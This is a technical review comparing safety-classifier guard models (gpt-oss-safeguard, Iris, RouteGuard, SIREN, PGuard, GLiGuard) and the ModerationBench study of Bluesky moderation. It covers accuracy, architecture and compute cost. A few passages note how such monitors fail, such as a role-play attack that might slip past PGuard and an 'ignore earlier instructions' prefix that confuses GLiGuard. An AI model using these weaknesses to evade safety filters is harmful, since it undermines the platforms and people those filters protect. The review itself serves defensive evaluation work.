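Two outside teams have compared gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with gpt-oss-20b, but only on classification. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) evaluates both models on five public datasets and on a test whose policies the team generated from public safety data. The table gives F1 in percent.

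| Model | Five public datasets | New policies | Average output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, default effort | 87.7 | 85.9 | 440 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 91.2 | 86.7 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 90.6 | 86.6 | 570 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.8 | 77.7 | 1,600 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.6 | 88.8 | 121 |

At medium effort, safety training added 2.9 points on the public datasets, with more than half of the gain coming from WildGuardTest. It added only 0.7 points on new policies, which OpenAI designed the model to handle. Gemma 4, a general model from Google, did better on new policies without any specialised training. An operator may therefore gain more from a newer general model than from safety training on an older one.

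Different scoring rules partly explain the gap between the small gain on new policies and OpenAI's result. Kazemi Rad and colleagues gave each model several policies but counted an item as a violation if it broke any of them, so a model could name the wrong policy and still get the item right. OpenAI's rule requires every verdict to be correct, so it detects improvements that the looser rule misses.

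The guard's scores fell sharply at high effort, to below those of the original model, possibly because its reasoning sometimes exceeded the permitted length before it reached a verdict. An operator who chooses high effort for safety could pay for eight times as many tokens as at low effort and get worse decisions.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) found a much larger difference. On 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected 89.0% of the harmful ones and gpt-oss-20b 61.9%. Both raised only a few false alarms. However, the general model returned a usable verdict on only 1,124 of the 1,400 requests, compared with 1,391 for the guard, and the detection rates exclude the rest. The prompts also differed, as all general models received one short instruction to answer 1 or 0, while each guard received its own format.

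The 27-point gap therefore combines the effects of training and the prompt, and it leaves out the fifth of the general model's results that had no verdict. Those missing verdicts suggest that safety training also made the model far more reliable at returning a label, which matters as much in a live filter as the accuracy of the labels.

In the same test, gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5% of harmful requests without any safety-classification training, more than the smaller guard did. The smaller guard beat gpt-oss-120b on every one of OpenAI's own tests. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline content, so a general sense of what is harmful was enough for their test, whereas OpenAI's tests required models to apply the policies supplied.

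### Measurements from other developers

Few developers publish tests of how much general capability their guard models lost in training. NVIDIA and Mistral AI have both compared guards with their base models, but on safety classification, which shows what training added. Some guards cannot be given the usual tests because their developers removed the layer that generates text. Developers of other guards have less reason to leave these tests out. Joshi and colleagues found that they would choose the same training settings using three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals of harmful prompts, as they would using all nine. A developer could run such a set with modest resources.

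One exception is *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026). Its models are small encoders, which read a text together with a list of possible labels and score each label without generating text. The largest, Omni, has 209 million parameters and started from GLiNER2, a general model of the same size and design. The team tested Omni and GLiNER2 on sentiment (SST-2) and on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types (Banking77). The last two rows of the table show two smaller guards that did not start from GLiNER2. The safety column gives the average F1 over five tests, and the other columns give accuracy, all in percent.

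| Model | Safety | Sentiment | Bank questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER2 | 66.6 | 86 | 70 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 76.9 | 74 | 59 |
| GLiNER Guard, 147 million parameters | 73.8 | 62 | 8 |
| GLiNER Guard, 145 million parameters | 74.3 | 50 | 1 |

Omni gained about 10 points on safety and lost 11 or 12 on each of the other tasks, a much worse tradeoff than in most of OpenAI's knowledge tests. Omni is hundreds of times smaller than gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, but the training, data and tests also differ, so the comparison can't show whether size explains the difference.

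The two smaller guards scored at or near chance on most of the general tasks, but came within about 3 points of Omni on safety. On requests from Aegis 2.0, they scored slightly higher than Omni, at 80.2 compared with 79.8. Omni's advantage was largest on PolyGuard, a multilingual set, where it scored 58.9 on chatbot responses and the smaller guards scored about 49. Apparently, a classifier for familiar harms doesn't need most of these general skills, while judging answers in many languages benefits more from starting with a broadly capable model. Omni is also larger, which may account for some of the difference.

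### Where labelled examples still win

OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. In its user guide, OpenAI expects classifiers trained on only thousands of examples to beat it too. OpenAI publishes no figures for either claim.

The claim is plausible because labels contain information that a written policy leaves out. If a policy bans "graphic" violence, thousands of decisions by trained reviewers show roughly where they draw the line, whereas a model given only the policy must infer this. The advantage depends on having labels made under the operator's own rules. Minko and colleagues trained Omni on about 467,000 examples from many sources, and it still averaged 76.9 on their public tests, against 83.3 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is a hundred times larger.

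Reasoning from a policy also takes a lot of computing power. In some recent product launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. But it can change a policy on a live service faster than it could retrain a classifier. The open models give other companies the same option. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of rules for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, that developers can use without collecting any labels.

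## Experiments in how much of the general model a classifier needs

A guard model may still classify well after losing some general ability in training, but that alone doesn't show how much of the original model it uses. Several developers have tested this more directly. Some remove layers from a general model or divide the task among small specialist models. Others attach a small classifier to an unchanged general model, or start from a much smaller kind of model.

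### Cutting a model from 32 layers to 18

Ovalle and colleagues built Iris Content Guard from a 32-layer general model that their company, Reflection, had trained. To decide how many layers to keep, they fitted a probe to each one. A probe is a simple classifier, here a logistic regression, that predicts from a layer's hidden state whether the text breaks any rule. The model's weights stay fixed, so a good score means that the layer's hidden state already contains this information in an easily readable form.

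The probes' scores are recall averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. At layer 18, the probes scored 0.770 on requests and 0.619 on responses, compared with 0.696 and 0.512 at layer 32. A likely reason is that the last layers of a language model mostly turn its representation of the text into a prediction of the next word, which a classifier doesn't need.

The probe test used only 514 requests and 552 responses, and it measured the model before any safety training. Fine-tuning might have made the upper layers more useful, and the team doesn't report results for a fine-tuned 32-layer version to compare against. The probe results are good evidence that signs of a violation appear early in the network, but they can't show that removing 14 layers didn't reduce accuracy.

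The team also cut the number of experts, the small networks inside each mixture-of-experts layer, from 256 to 128. It ran 34,100 training examples through the model and kept the experts that received the most tokens. These had received 78% of token assignments on average, compared with the 50% expected if tokens were spread evenly. This step saves memory but little computation, because each token still passes through eight experts per layer.

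In the last step, the team replaced text generation with the 14 category scores and trained the whole network. A panel of language models labelled 60,361 training examples, and a 52-layer teacher model supplied probabilities for another 106,978. Many harms overlap, so an example labelled as fraud might also be an illegal activity that the panel had not marked. The team therefore treated each harmful example as a definite "no" for at most one unrelated category and ignored the other unmarked categories. Iris takes little compute to run, but it learned its policy from larger models, so training still required their general ability.

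### Results on the developer's own test

The team's own test, Iris Safety Evaluations, has 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses, ranging from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Every model except Iris and Qwen3Guard received Iris's policy in its prompt. The table gives F1 at each model's normal setting, then the share of harmful items the model caught while flagging at most 5% or 10% of safe ones. All figures are percentages.

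| Model | F1, requests | F1, responses | Requests caught, 5% limit | Responses caught, 5% limit | Requests caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8 | 89.0 | 78.6 | 93.2 | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5 | 80.3 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 87.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 81.3 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1 | 78.6 | 66.1 | 39.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 78.4 | 73.9 | 43.2 | 66.3 | 57.9 |
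| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 35.4 | 74.9 |
| Shieldstral | 73.5 | 71.0 | 40.4 | 65.7 | 55.3 |

DeepSeek and Iris have almost the same F1 on requests, but at the 5% limit Iris catches 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek 46.6%. This gap is a poor measure of how well DeepSeek recognises harm, because most of DeepSeek's scores are close to 0 or 1. At its normal setting, it flags 8.6% of safe requests and catches about 87% of harmful ones. To get from 8.6% down to 5%, an operator has to discard a large block of correct flags along with the false ones. At a 10% limit, DeepSeek is only 1.3 points behind Iris on requests. Iris keeps a clearer lead on responses, catching 97.5% of the harmful ones at that limit, compared with 87.0% for GLM, the next best model.

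The results in the table also depend on how long the models reason. The general models and gpt-oss-safeguard ran at their highest effort. At low effort, Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit instead of 66.1%, and 57.2% of harmful responses instead of 39.5%. Low effort reduced the share of harmful requests that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught from 66.1% to 40.6%, although the two runs used different server software. None of the lower-effort runs outperformed Iris.

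Iris had an advantage on this test unrelated to its design, because it had learned from tens of thousands of examples labelled under Reflection's policy. Qwen3Guard applied its own policy, and the other models read Reflection's for the first time in the prompt. The result supports OpenAI's claim that a classifier with plenty of labelled examples can beat a model that reasons from a written policy, but it is weaker evidence that Iris judges harm better in general. Language models also decided the labels for the responses, although different models had labelled the training data.

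The breakdown by category is a rough check on whether Iris lost useful knowledge with its upper layers, but the test is too small to establish a weakness in technical subjects. At the 5% limit, Iris trailed the best other model on requests about chemical weapons (61.1% against 65.6%), hacking (76.3% against 80.6%) and illegal activities (76.4% against 78.2%). The first two are technical subjects on which a larger model might know more. However, the gap on chemical weapons amounts to seven requests out of 157, and Iris was far ahead on biological weapons (81.5% against 62.3%).

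### Public labels that conflict with the policy

Ovalle and colleagues also ran Iris on ten public test sets. They had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash judge every item under Iris's policy, and removed an item if both models disagreed with its public label. This removed 16.0% of 5,582 requests and 16.2% of 7,650 responses. The share removed ranged from 2.5% of XSTest responses to 41.8% of HarmBench requests.

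About 89% of the removed items had a "harmful" label, so the main difference is that Iris's policy is narrower. Several of its categories, such as cyber offences and chemical weapons, cover only content that materially enables the harm. The 16% is therefore the rate of conflict with one company's policy, as two language models interpreted it, not an error rate.

The table gives average F1 before and after the filtering.

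| Model | Requests, all | Requests, filtered | Responses, all | Responses, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 0.816 | 0.941 | 0.820 | 0.933 |
| Shieldstral | 0.819 | 0.874 | 0.853 | 0.904 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.770 | 0.940 | 0.778 | 0.939 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.779 | 0.942 | 0.781 | 0.931 |

On the original labels, Shieldstral scores highest on both requests and responses. It was trained on public safety datasets, so it may have reproduced their labelling patterns even with Iris's policy in its prompt. After filtering, Iris, DeepSeek and GLM have almost equal scores. The filter favours DeepSeek and GLM because it removes the items whose public label both models judged wrong. Iris does not benefit as directly, so its result is the most convincing of the three, but a filter based on judges from outside the comparison would have been fairer.

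Iris's developers gave up several abilities to lower its cost. The classifier can't apply a new policy or explain a decision. The developers intend it only for English and have not tested it on conversations in which an AI agent uses tools. Pruning seems to have preserved its ability to handle long inputs, since the team found no decline in performance on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens.

### Dividing the task among specialists

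Iris covers 14 kinds of harm with one network. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that different kinds of harm interfere with one another, because each needs its own boundary between safe and unsafe. For instance, an AI agent that deletes emails without permission breaks a rule unrelated to offensive language.

To test this, Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo, a set of 32,460 items from nine existing datasets, relabeled under 15 categories. About 35% of the unsafe items belong to more than one category. They call the benchmark human-annotated, but 62% of the labels came from unanimous agreement among three language models, and people decided only the other 12,327. A mistake that all three models made would have stayed in the data.

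RouteGuard, the system they propose, consists of a router and five specialists for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router reads the conversation and names the specialists that should see it, or none if it looks safe. If R(x) is the set of specialists chosen for conversation x, and E_i(x) is the set of violations that specialist i finds, the final answer is

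V(x) = ⋃ E_i(x), for all i in R(x)

Each specialist is a fine-tuned copy of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The table compares the specialists with single models trained on all the categories at once. The scores are macro-F1 in percent, averaged over the categories in each area.

| Area | Specialist, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Specialist, 8B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 93.6 | 83.1 |
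| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 74.2 |

Interference is clearest in agent safety, where the small specialist beats even the 8-billion-parameter single model by 11 points. Part of that gap may come from format, because much of the agent data is records of tool use, which don't look like ordinary conversation. In the other areas the gap is smaller, and at 8 billion parameters the single model is better on social risks. Hate speech, sexual content and political controversy may have enough in common for a model to benefit from learning them alongside other harms.

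The whole system gains much less than the agent results suggest. On new items from the same sources, RouteGuard with an 8-billion-parameter router had a macro-F1 of 71.0%, compared with 70.5% for the best fine-tuned single model. RouteGuard also had the advantage of size, because its specialists add 3 billion parameters. With a 4-billion-parameter router, the system has about 7 billion parameters and scores 70.2%, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter single model.

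RouteGuard did better on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data, neither of which was in its training set. Its micro-F1 for naming the right categories was 53%, compared with 46% for a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3. The two models had almost the same F1 for separating safe from unsafe content (66.3% and 66.1%). Routing therefore seems to help more with naming an unfamiliar violation than with detecting it.

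Specialist models also make it easier to cover a new threat. The developer trains one more small model, leaves the others unchanged and updates the router with a fifth of the combined data. When Mo and colleagues trained single models on one area after another, the models lost accuracy on the earlier areas, as expected from research on forgetting.

Size made little difference to the specialist models' scores. In agent safety, the versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 94.4%, 94.9% and 93.6%. A larger model evidently adds little when the task is narrow and has its own labelled examples.

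### Small adapters on an unchanged model

A company that runs its own chatbot already has a capable general model in memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets it add a classifier without changing that model. For a weight matrix W, the developer trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. LoRA-Guard uses this kind of adapter for moderation. The chatbot's model runs with the adapter when it classifies a message and without it when it answers the user, so safety training cannot damage the chatbot's other abilities.

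Using an adapter mainly saves memory. The adapter changes the hidden states throughout the network, so the model has to process the text once to classify it and again to answer it.

Some classification tasks may not need a language model. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found that classifiers based on word and character frequencies detected familiar jailbreaks as well as a LoRA-adapted Gemma 2B did, at about a fifth of the cost. On jailbreaks from unfamiliar sources, however, the frequency-based classifiers had an F1 below 0.43.

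### Reading the model's internal states

A classifier can avoid the second pass by using the hidden states that the chatbot computes anyway. SIREN does this with a general model whose weights stay fixed. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built it in four steps:

1. Average each layer's hidden state over all the tokens in the text.
2. Fit a probe to each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and keep only the units with large weights.
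3. Give more weight to layers whose probes did well on validation data.
4. Feed the selected units from all layers into a small network that outputs "harmful" or "safe".

For a general model with 4 billion parameters, the added network has 14 million. Each existing guard in the comparison started from the same general model that SIREN reads, which is an unusual control for differences between starting models. The table gives average macro-F1 on seven benchmarks, in percent.

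| General model | SIREN | Guard made from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (Llama Guard 3) |

Increasing the general model from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters added only 1.1 points. The signal also occupies a small part of the network. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 571 of 32,706 units were enough for an F1 of 84.0%. As in Iris's parent model, the middle layers gave the best probes. In Qwen3-4B, the best single layer reached about 79%, and combining layers added about 8 points.

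SIREN's lead over the guards is less secure because Jiao and colleagues trained it on the training portions of all seven benchmarks, while the guards used their existing policies. Fitting a model to a benchmark's labels can by itself raise its score a lot. When Mo and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on GuardZoo's labels, its F1 for unsafe items rose from 79% to 91%, a larger gain than SIREN's lead over either Qwen3Guard model.

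A later test by a competing team supports this explanation. In *PGuard*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter SIREN on six sets of requests, where it averaged 0.741, compared with 0.814 for Qwen3Guard. SIREN was well ahead on OpenAI's moderation data, which it had trained on, but scored only 0.558 on S-Eval, which it had not trained on. It also flagged about 22% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. However, Jiao and colleagues found that SIREN beat the guards on one unfamiliar test, a set of reasoning traces from other models, so its performance on new material is mixed.

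### Adding a guard to a running chatbot

PGuard, from Alibaba, applies the same idea to answers that are still being generated. It reads three layers of the chatbot's model at each token and mixes them. If h_i is the hidden state at layer i, the mixture is

x = Σ g_i h_i, with g_i = exp(w · h_i) / Σ exp(w · h_j)

where w is a learned set of weights. The mix can therefore change from token to token. The simplest version classifies each mixture separately, while other versions also keep a running summary of the text so far. Unlike SIREN, PGuard assigns content to detailed categories, 29 in all, and an operator can set a threshold for each.

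Lin and colleagues trained PGuard on about 229,000 text examples. The version with a recurrent summary (GRU), attached to Qwen3.5-9B, averaged an F1 of 0.836 on requests and 0.860 on responses. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, which are separate 8-billion-parameter models, scored 0.814 and 0.833 on requests and 0.866 and 0.881 on responses. PGuard raised more false alarms than either on requests that only sound dangerous, flagging 13.7% of them, compared with 10.3% for Qwen3Guard and 4.0% for YuFeng-XGuard. It flagged 3.8% of ordinary harmless requests, fewer than either.

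Lin and colleagues trained the same design on models of very different sizes, which gives the most direct evidence on how much general ability helps. Moving from a 9-billion-parameter model to a 122-billion-parameter one raised the GRU version's F1 from 0.836 to 0.851 on text requests, but on responses it went from 0.860 to 0.857. Size seemed to matter more on requests that combined images with text in several languages, where the simplest version rose from 0.627 to 0.863. However, the GRU version started higher on these requests, at 0.788, and fell slightly to 0.774, so a better classifier may be able to make up for a smaller model.

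Of the unsafe responses PGuard detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. Some of these early flags may reflect the user's request, which the model has already read, more than the response itself. PGuard can use only the information that the chatbot's model represents. Lin and colleagues warn that an attack, possibly one using role-play, might produce harmful text without leaving a clear signal in the layers PGuard reads. A company that switches to a new chatbot model has to select layers and train the guard again.

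### A classifier with 0.3 billion parameters

*GLiGuard*, by contrast, does not use a large model. Like GLiNER Guard, a separate family discussed earlier, it is a small encoder that scores labels instead of generating text. Its input lists the tasks and their possible labels, with a marker before each label, followed by the text to be classified. The encoder processes all of this together, and a small classifier then turns each marker's hidden state into a score. A single pass can classify a message as safe or unsafe and identify which of 14 harms it involves and which of 11 jailbreak methods it uses.

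The next table gives F1 scores, in percent, for GLiGuard and the other designs on four public tests. The scores come from three studies, but two of them tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and their scores for it differed by at most 0.6 points on each test, so a rough comparison is reasonable.

| Guard | Aegis 2.0, requests | WildGuard, requests | OpenAI Moderation | BeaverTails, responses |
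|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard, 0.3B | 85.2 | 87.5 | 69.0 | 81.1 |
| PGuard (GRU) on Qwen3.5-9B | 84.8 | 85.2 | 78.2 | 83.5 |
| SIREN on Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 82.2 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Iris Content Guard | 80.1 | 89.0 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86.1 | 88.9 | 68.8 | 86.6 |

GLiGuard comes within 1.5 points of Qwen3Guard on Aegis and WildGuard with about a twenty-fifth of the parameters. It was trained on WildGuard's training data, so its Aegis score is better evidence than its WildGuard score that a small encoder can recognise familiar harms in a new dataset. Its low score on OpenAI's data is partly due to the developers' decision to count a message as unsafe if GLiGuard flags any harm, even when its main classification is "safe". This rule raised average F1 on requests from 87.0% to 87.7% but lowered F1 on OpenAI's data from 73.0% to 69.0%.

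GLiGuard's developers rank it second of seven guards at classifying responses, with an average of 82.7%. That rank depends on SafeRLHF, where they report 84.5% for GLiGuard and 70.5% for Qwen3Guard. Lin and colleagues measured 90.9% for the same Qwen3Guard model on a test of the same name, so the two teams probably used different versions or scoring rules. Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard would average 82%, compared with almost 89% for both Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. GLiGuard's worst result is 74.3%, on XSTest responses.

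GLiGuard's errors suggest that a small model has trouble judging a text by more than its surface features. It flagged a harmless request for marketing help because the request began by telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, and it missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. Larger models make these kinds of mistakes too, though probably less often.

### Computing costs

For one item, the main part of the computation is roughly

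operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

where the tokens include those the model reads and those it writes. Ovalle and colleagues calculated the cost per item on their own test, assuming that the server reads the policy once and reuses the result.

| Model and reasoning effort | Active parameters | Tokens written | Computation, Iris = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 3.2B | 0 | 1.0 |
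| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low | 3.6B | 146 | 1.5 |
| Shieldstral | 3.4B | 1 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high | 3.6B | 1,758 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, highest | 8B reading, 16B writing | 627 | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, low | 18B | 20 | 6.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, highest | 18B | 930 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, highest | 25.6B | 766 | 14.2 |

The number of active parameters affects computation more here than the length of the answer does. GLM writes only 20 tokens at low effort but still needs 6.5 times as much computation as Iris. Generating no text is therefore only part of the reason Iris needs less computation than the general models. Iris does need more memory than the smaller classifiers. It has to keep all 28.7 billion parameters available, which takes a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas Shieldstral has 3.8 billion parameters and GLiGuard has 0.3 billion.

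GLiGuard's developers measured time instead of operations. On a text of 64 tokens, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. At 1,024 tokens, they took 73 and 486 milliseconds. Much of this gap comes from the length of Qwen3Guard's written answer. ShieldGemma 27B, which is more than three times as large as Qwen3Guard but answers with a single token, took 85 milliseconds on the shorter text.

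The developers also ran the larger guards with general-purpose software, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was no faster than the 8-billion-parameter one. Better serving software would probably narrow the speed gap, since NVIDIA reports about 33 milliseconds for its 4-billion-parameter Nemotron guard, though under different conditions. Minko and colleagues found a similar gap with their own encoders, the fastest of which took 19 milliseconds per request, compared with 744 for WildGuard.

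Classifiers that read internal states add the least overhead to a running chatbot. In tests with models of 9 to 122 billion parameters, PGuard delayed the first token of an answer by at most 3.6% and slowed later tokens by at most 3.1%. Running a second large model as a guard took up to 2.7 times the computing resources of the chatbot alone. Jiao and colleagues estimate that SIREN needs about a quarter of the computation of a guard that writes four tokens. That difference seems too large to come from writing the four tokens, because a model that has processed a 200-token text and stored the results needs only about 2% more computation to write them.

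These savings depend on the chatbot's model having already processed the text. A company reviewing stored conversations, the task Iris is meant for, would have to run the 9-billion-parameter model again to get PGuard's scores, so Iris or GLiGuard would need less computation. A company also can't use PGuard or SIREN if it rents its chatbot through a service that doesn't expose the model's hidden states.

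### Flexibility in small models

None of these classifiers has been shown to follow an unfamiliar written policy. GLiGuard's input format comes closest, because an operator lists the labels in the input. Its developers randomly removed and reordered labels during training so that it would learn to use the list, but they tested only the tasks it had learned and leave other labelling schemes to future work. PGuard has separate thresholds that an operator can adjust, but only within its 29 categories. SIREN outputs only "harmful" or "safe".

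Small models may be able to regain some flexibility with little training. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) started with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which does poorly on logs of AI agents' work and on policies supplied by the user. They took 1,000 cases from public datasets and rewrote each in several formats, including a conversation, an agent's tool-use log and an exchange between agents. Training rewarded the model for representing all versions of a case similarly and penalised it for being more confident on one version than its accuracy on the others justified.

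Training on 1,000 cases raised F1 by 57 points on a set of agent records and by 61 and 18 points on two tests with supplied policies. On standard requests and responses, F1 fell by only 0.35 points on average. Because 1,000 cases are too few to teach the model much about new kinds of harm, the original model evidently had more usable ability than its first scores indicated.

Some of the improvement on supplied policies could come from flagging more often. The original model's F1 on one of the two sets was below 40%, and a program that flags everything would easily beat that on a balanced set. A stricter test, with pairs of opposing policies, is still needed to settle this.

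## Evidence from posts on a live platform

ModerationBench is a set of about 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. It is closer to the work of a real moderation team than most of the tests described so far, which use texts that researchers wrote, chose for their difficulty or took from older datasets. Majumdar and colleagues labelled the posts under Bluesky's policy, recorded what Bluesky's moderation system had done with each one, and included a random sample in which violations are as rare as on the platform. They also compared Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral with general models from the same companies.

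### Four groups of posts

Between March and December 2025, the team collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million of Bluesky's moderation labels. It drew four groups from this material:

- Random posts: 1,000 posts, with the same number from each month.
- Moderated posts: 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels that range from pornography to rudeness.
- Near-moderated posts: unlabelled posts that closely resemble the moderated ones. The team searched 40 million posts for the nearest match to each moderated post in text and image.
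- Safe posts: 1,000 posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets, universities and government bodies.

According to the *ModerationBench* dataset card (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), the near-moderated group has 988 posts because the team did not look for matches to videos.

Two members of the team labelled 100 posts as a trial, discussed their disagreements and wrote rules for borderline cases such as artistic nudity and figurative threats. They then labelled every post independently, and a third member decided the cases they could not settle. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.813. They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, along with 83.7% of the moderated posts, 34.6% of the near-moderated ones and none of the safe ones.

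"Unsafe" is a broad category in this benchmark. Bluesky allows adult content that carries a label, so a tasteful nude photograph counts as unsafe even though it is legal and most guard models would classify it as safe.

### Bluesky's own system

Bluesky publishes every label it applies, so outsiders can check them. OpenAI has disclosed how it combines its deployed classifiers, but its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard gives accuracy figures only for test sets. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited Bluesky's labels from 2025.

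The system uses Hive's commercial classifier to score each image on 128 visual classes, and fixed rules turn some of those scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label. Human moderators apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The median labelling delay was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude".

The auditors agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample balanced across the nine categories. They agreed with all 111 "porn" labels but with only 51% of the "rude" ones. Almost all the "rude" posts were replies, and the auditors did not see the conversations around them, so Bluesky's moderators may have had good reasons for the labels the auditors rejected. Pornography is far more common among Bluesky's labels than in the balanced sample, so weighting each category's precision by how often Bluesky used the label raises the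 overall precision to about 95%.

Recall was much lower, at 22%. Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27 random posts that the auditors judged unsafe. Ten of the 27 involved harms that the automated part handles, and it caught six of them. Bluesky had labelled none of the other 17. Moderators usually see only posts that someone reports or the system flags, so they probably never read most of the missed posts.

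Singh and colleagues investigated why the automated part misses images by running Hive's classifier and a public version of Bluesky's rules on 336 unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones. The rules passed 289 posts, but two annotators judged 36 of these unsafe. In 22 of the 36, a relevant score was below its threshold. In the other 14, Hive gave high scores only to classes that the rules don't cover, such as "suggestive" images. Lower thresholds and extra rules would catch some of these posts but would also cause more false alarms. Bluesky may also have changed its rules since it published them in 2024.

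### General models with the full policy

Majumdar and colleagues gave the full policy to general models that accept images and asked them to choose one label or "no moderation". The table shows results for the random posts, except for the last column, which shows F1 for the near-moderated posts. The two columns of counts are calculated from the published rates.

| System | Unsafe posts caught, of 24 | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, near-moderated |
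|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 22 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 15 | 19 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 |

Gemini's F1 is almost three times Bluesky's, but the comparison somewhat understates Bluesky's performance. The published rates imply 988 scored posts with 24 violations, while the full random group has 1,000 posts with 27. The 12 missing posts are probably videos, which the dataset includes but the models did not receive. Bluesky caught all three violations among them. With those posts included, Bluesky's F1 would be 0.36, and Gemini's would be 0.57 if it missed all three violations and added no false positives.

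The gap in recall is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few violations. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 47% to 82% for Gemini and 4% to 31% for Bluesky. The ranking of the general models by recall is much less certain, since only two posts separate the highest from the lowest.

The other groups add less to the comparison with Bluesky. Bluesky scores zero on near-moderated posts because that group contains only posts it had left unlabelled. On moderated posts, all four models had an F1 of 0.92, but a program that flagged every post would get 0.91. None of the four flagged any of the safe posts, but these were announcements from universities and news outlets, which are easy to classify.

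Bluesky's system also works differently, acting on most text only after a report, while the models classify every post. A platform that wanted to match the models' recall would have to pay to run them on every post and deal with the extra flags. Bluesky received about 3.7 million posts a day during the study. At the rates in the table, Gemma 4 would flag about 143,000 of them a day, including some 83,000 false alarms. The model handled about 49 posts with text and an image per minute on one high-end processor, so keeping up with average traffic would take roughly 50 such processors. The computing cost looks manageable for a large platform, but the false alarms would be a serious problem if each flag automatically hid a post.

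### Definitions, reasons and detailed rules

The team tested four versions of the policy: only one-sentence label definitions, the definitions with the reasons from Bluesky's community guidelines, the definitions with the detailed rules, and all three together.

Models flagged the most posts when given only definitions, far more than the human annotators did. Adding the reasons reduced flagging on random posts for most models, and adding the rules reduced it for all of them. The detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. Some models flagged slightly more when given both the reasons and the rules than with the rules alone, but still less than with only definitions.

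These gains came from a small number of posts. Gemma 4 gave the same safe-or-unsafe verdict under every version of the policy on 95% of random posts, and Qwen3.5 did so on 96%. But only 24 posts were unsafe, so a few changed verdicts can make a large difference to precision. With 15 more false alarms under the full policy, Gemma's precision would have dropped from 0.42 to 0.30.

Longer definitions did not help in this way in NVIDIA's Aegis experiment, where the test labels came from other projects. Here the labels follow the same policy as the prompt, so the policy's exceptions affect which labels are correct.

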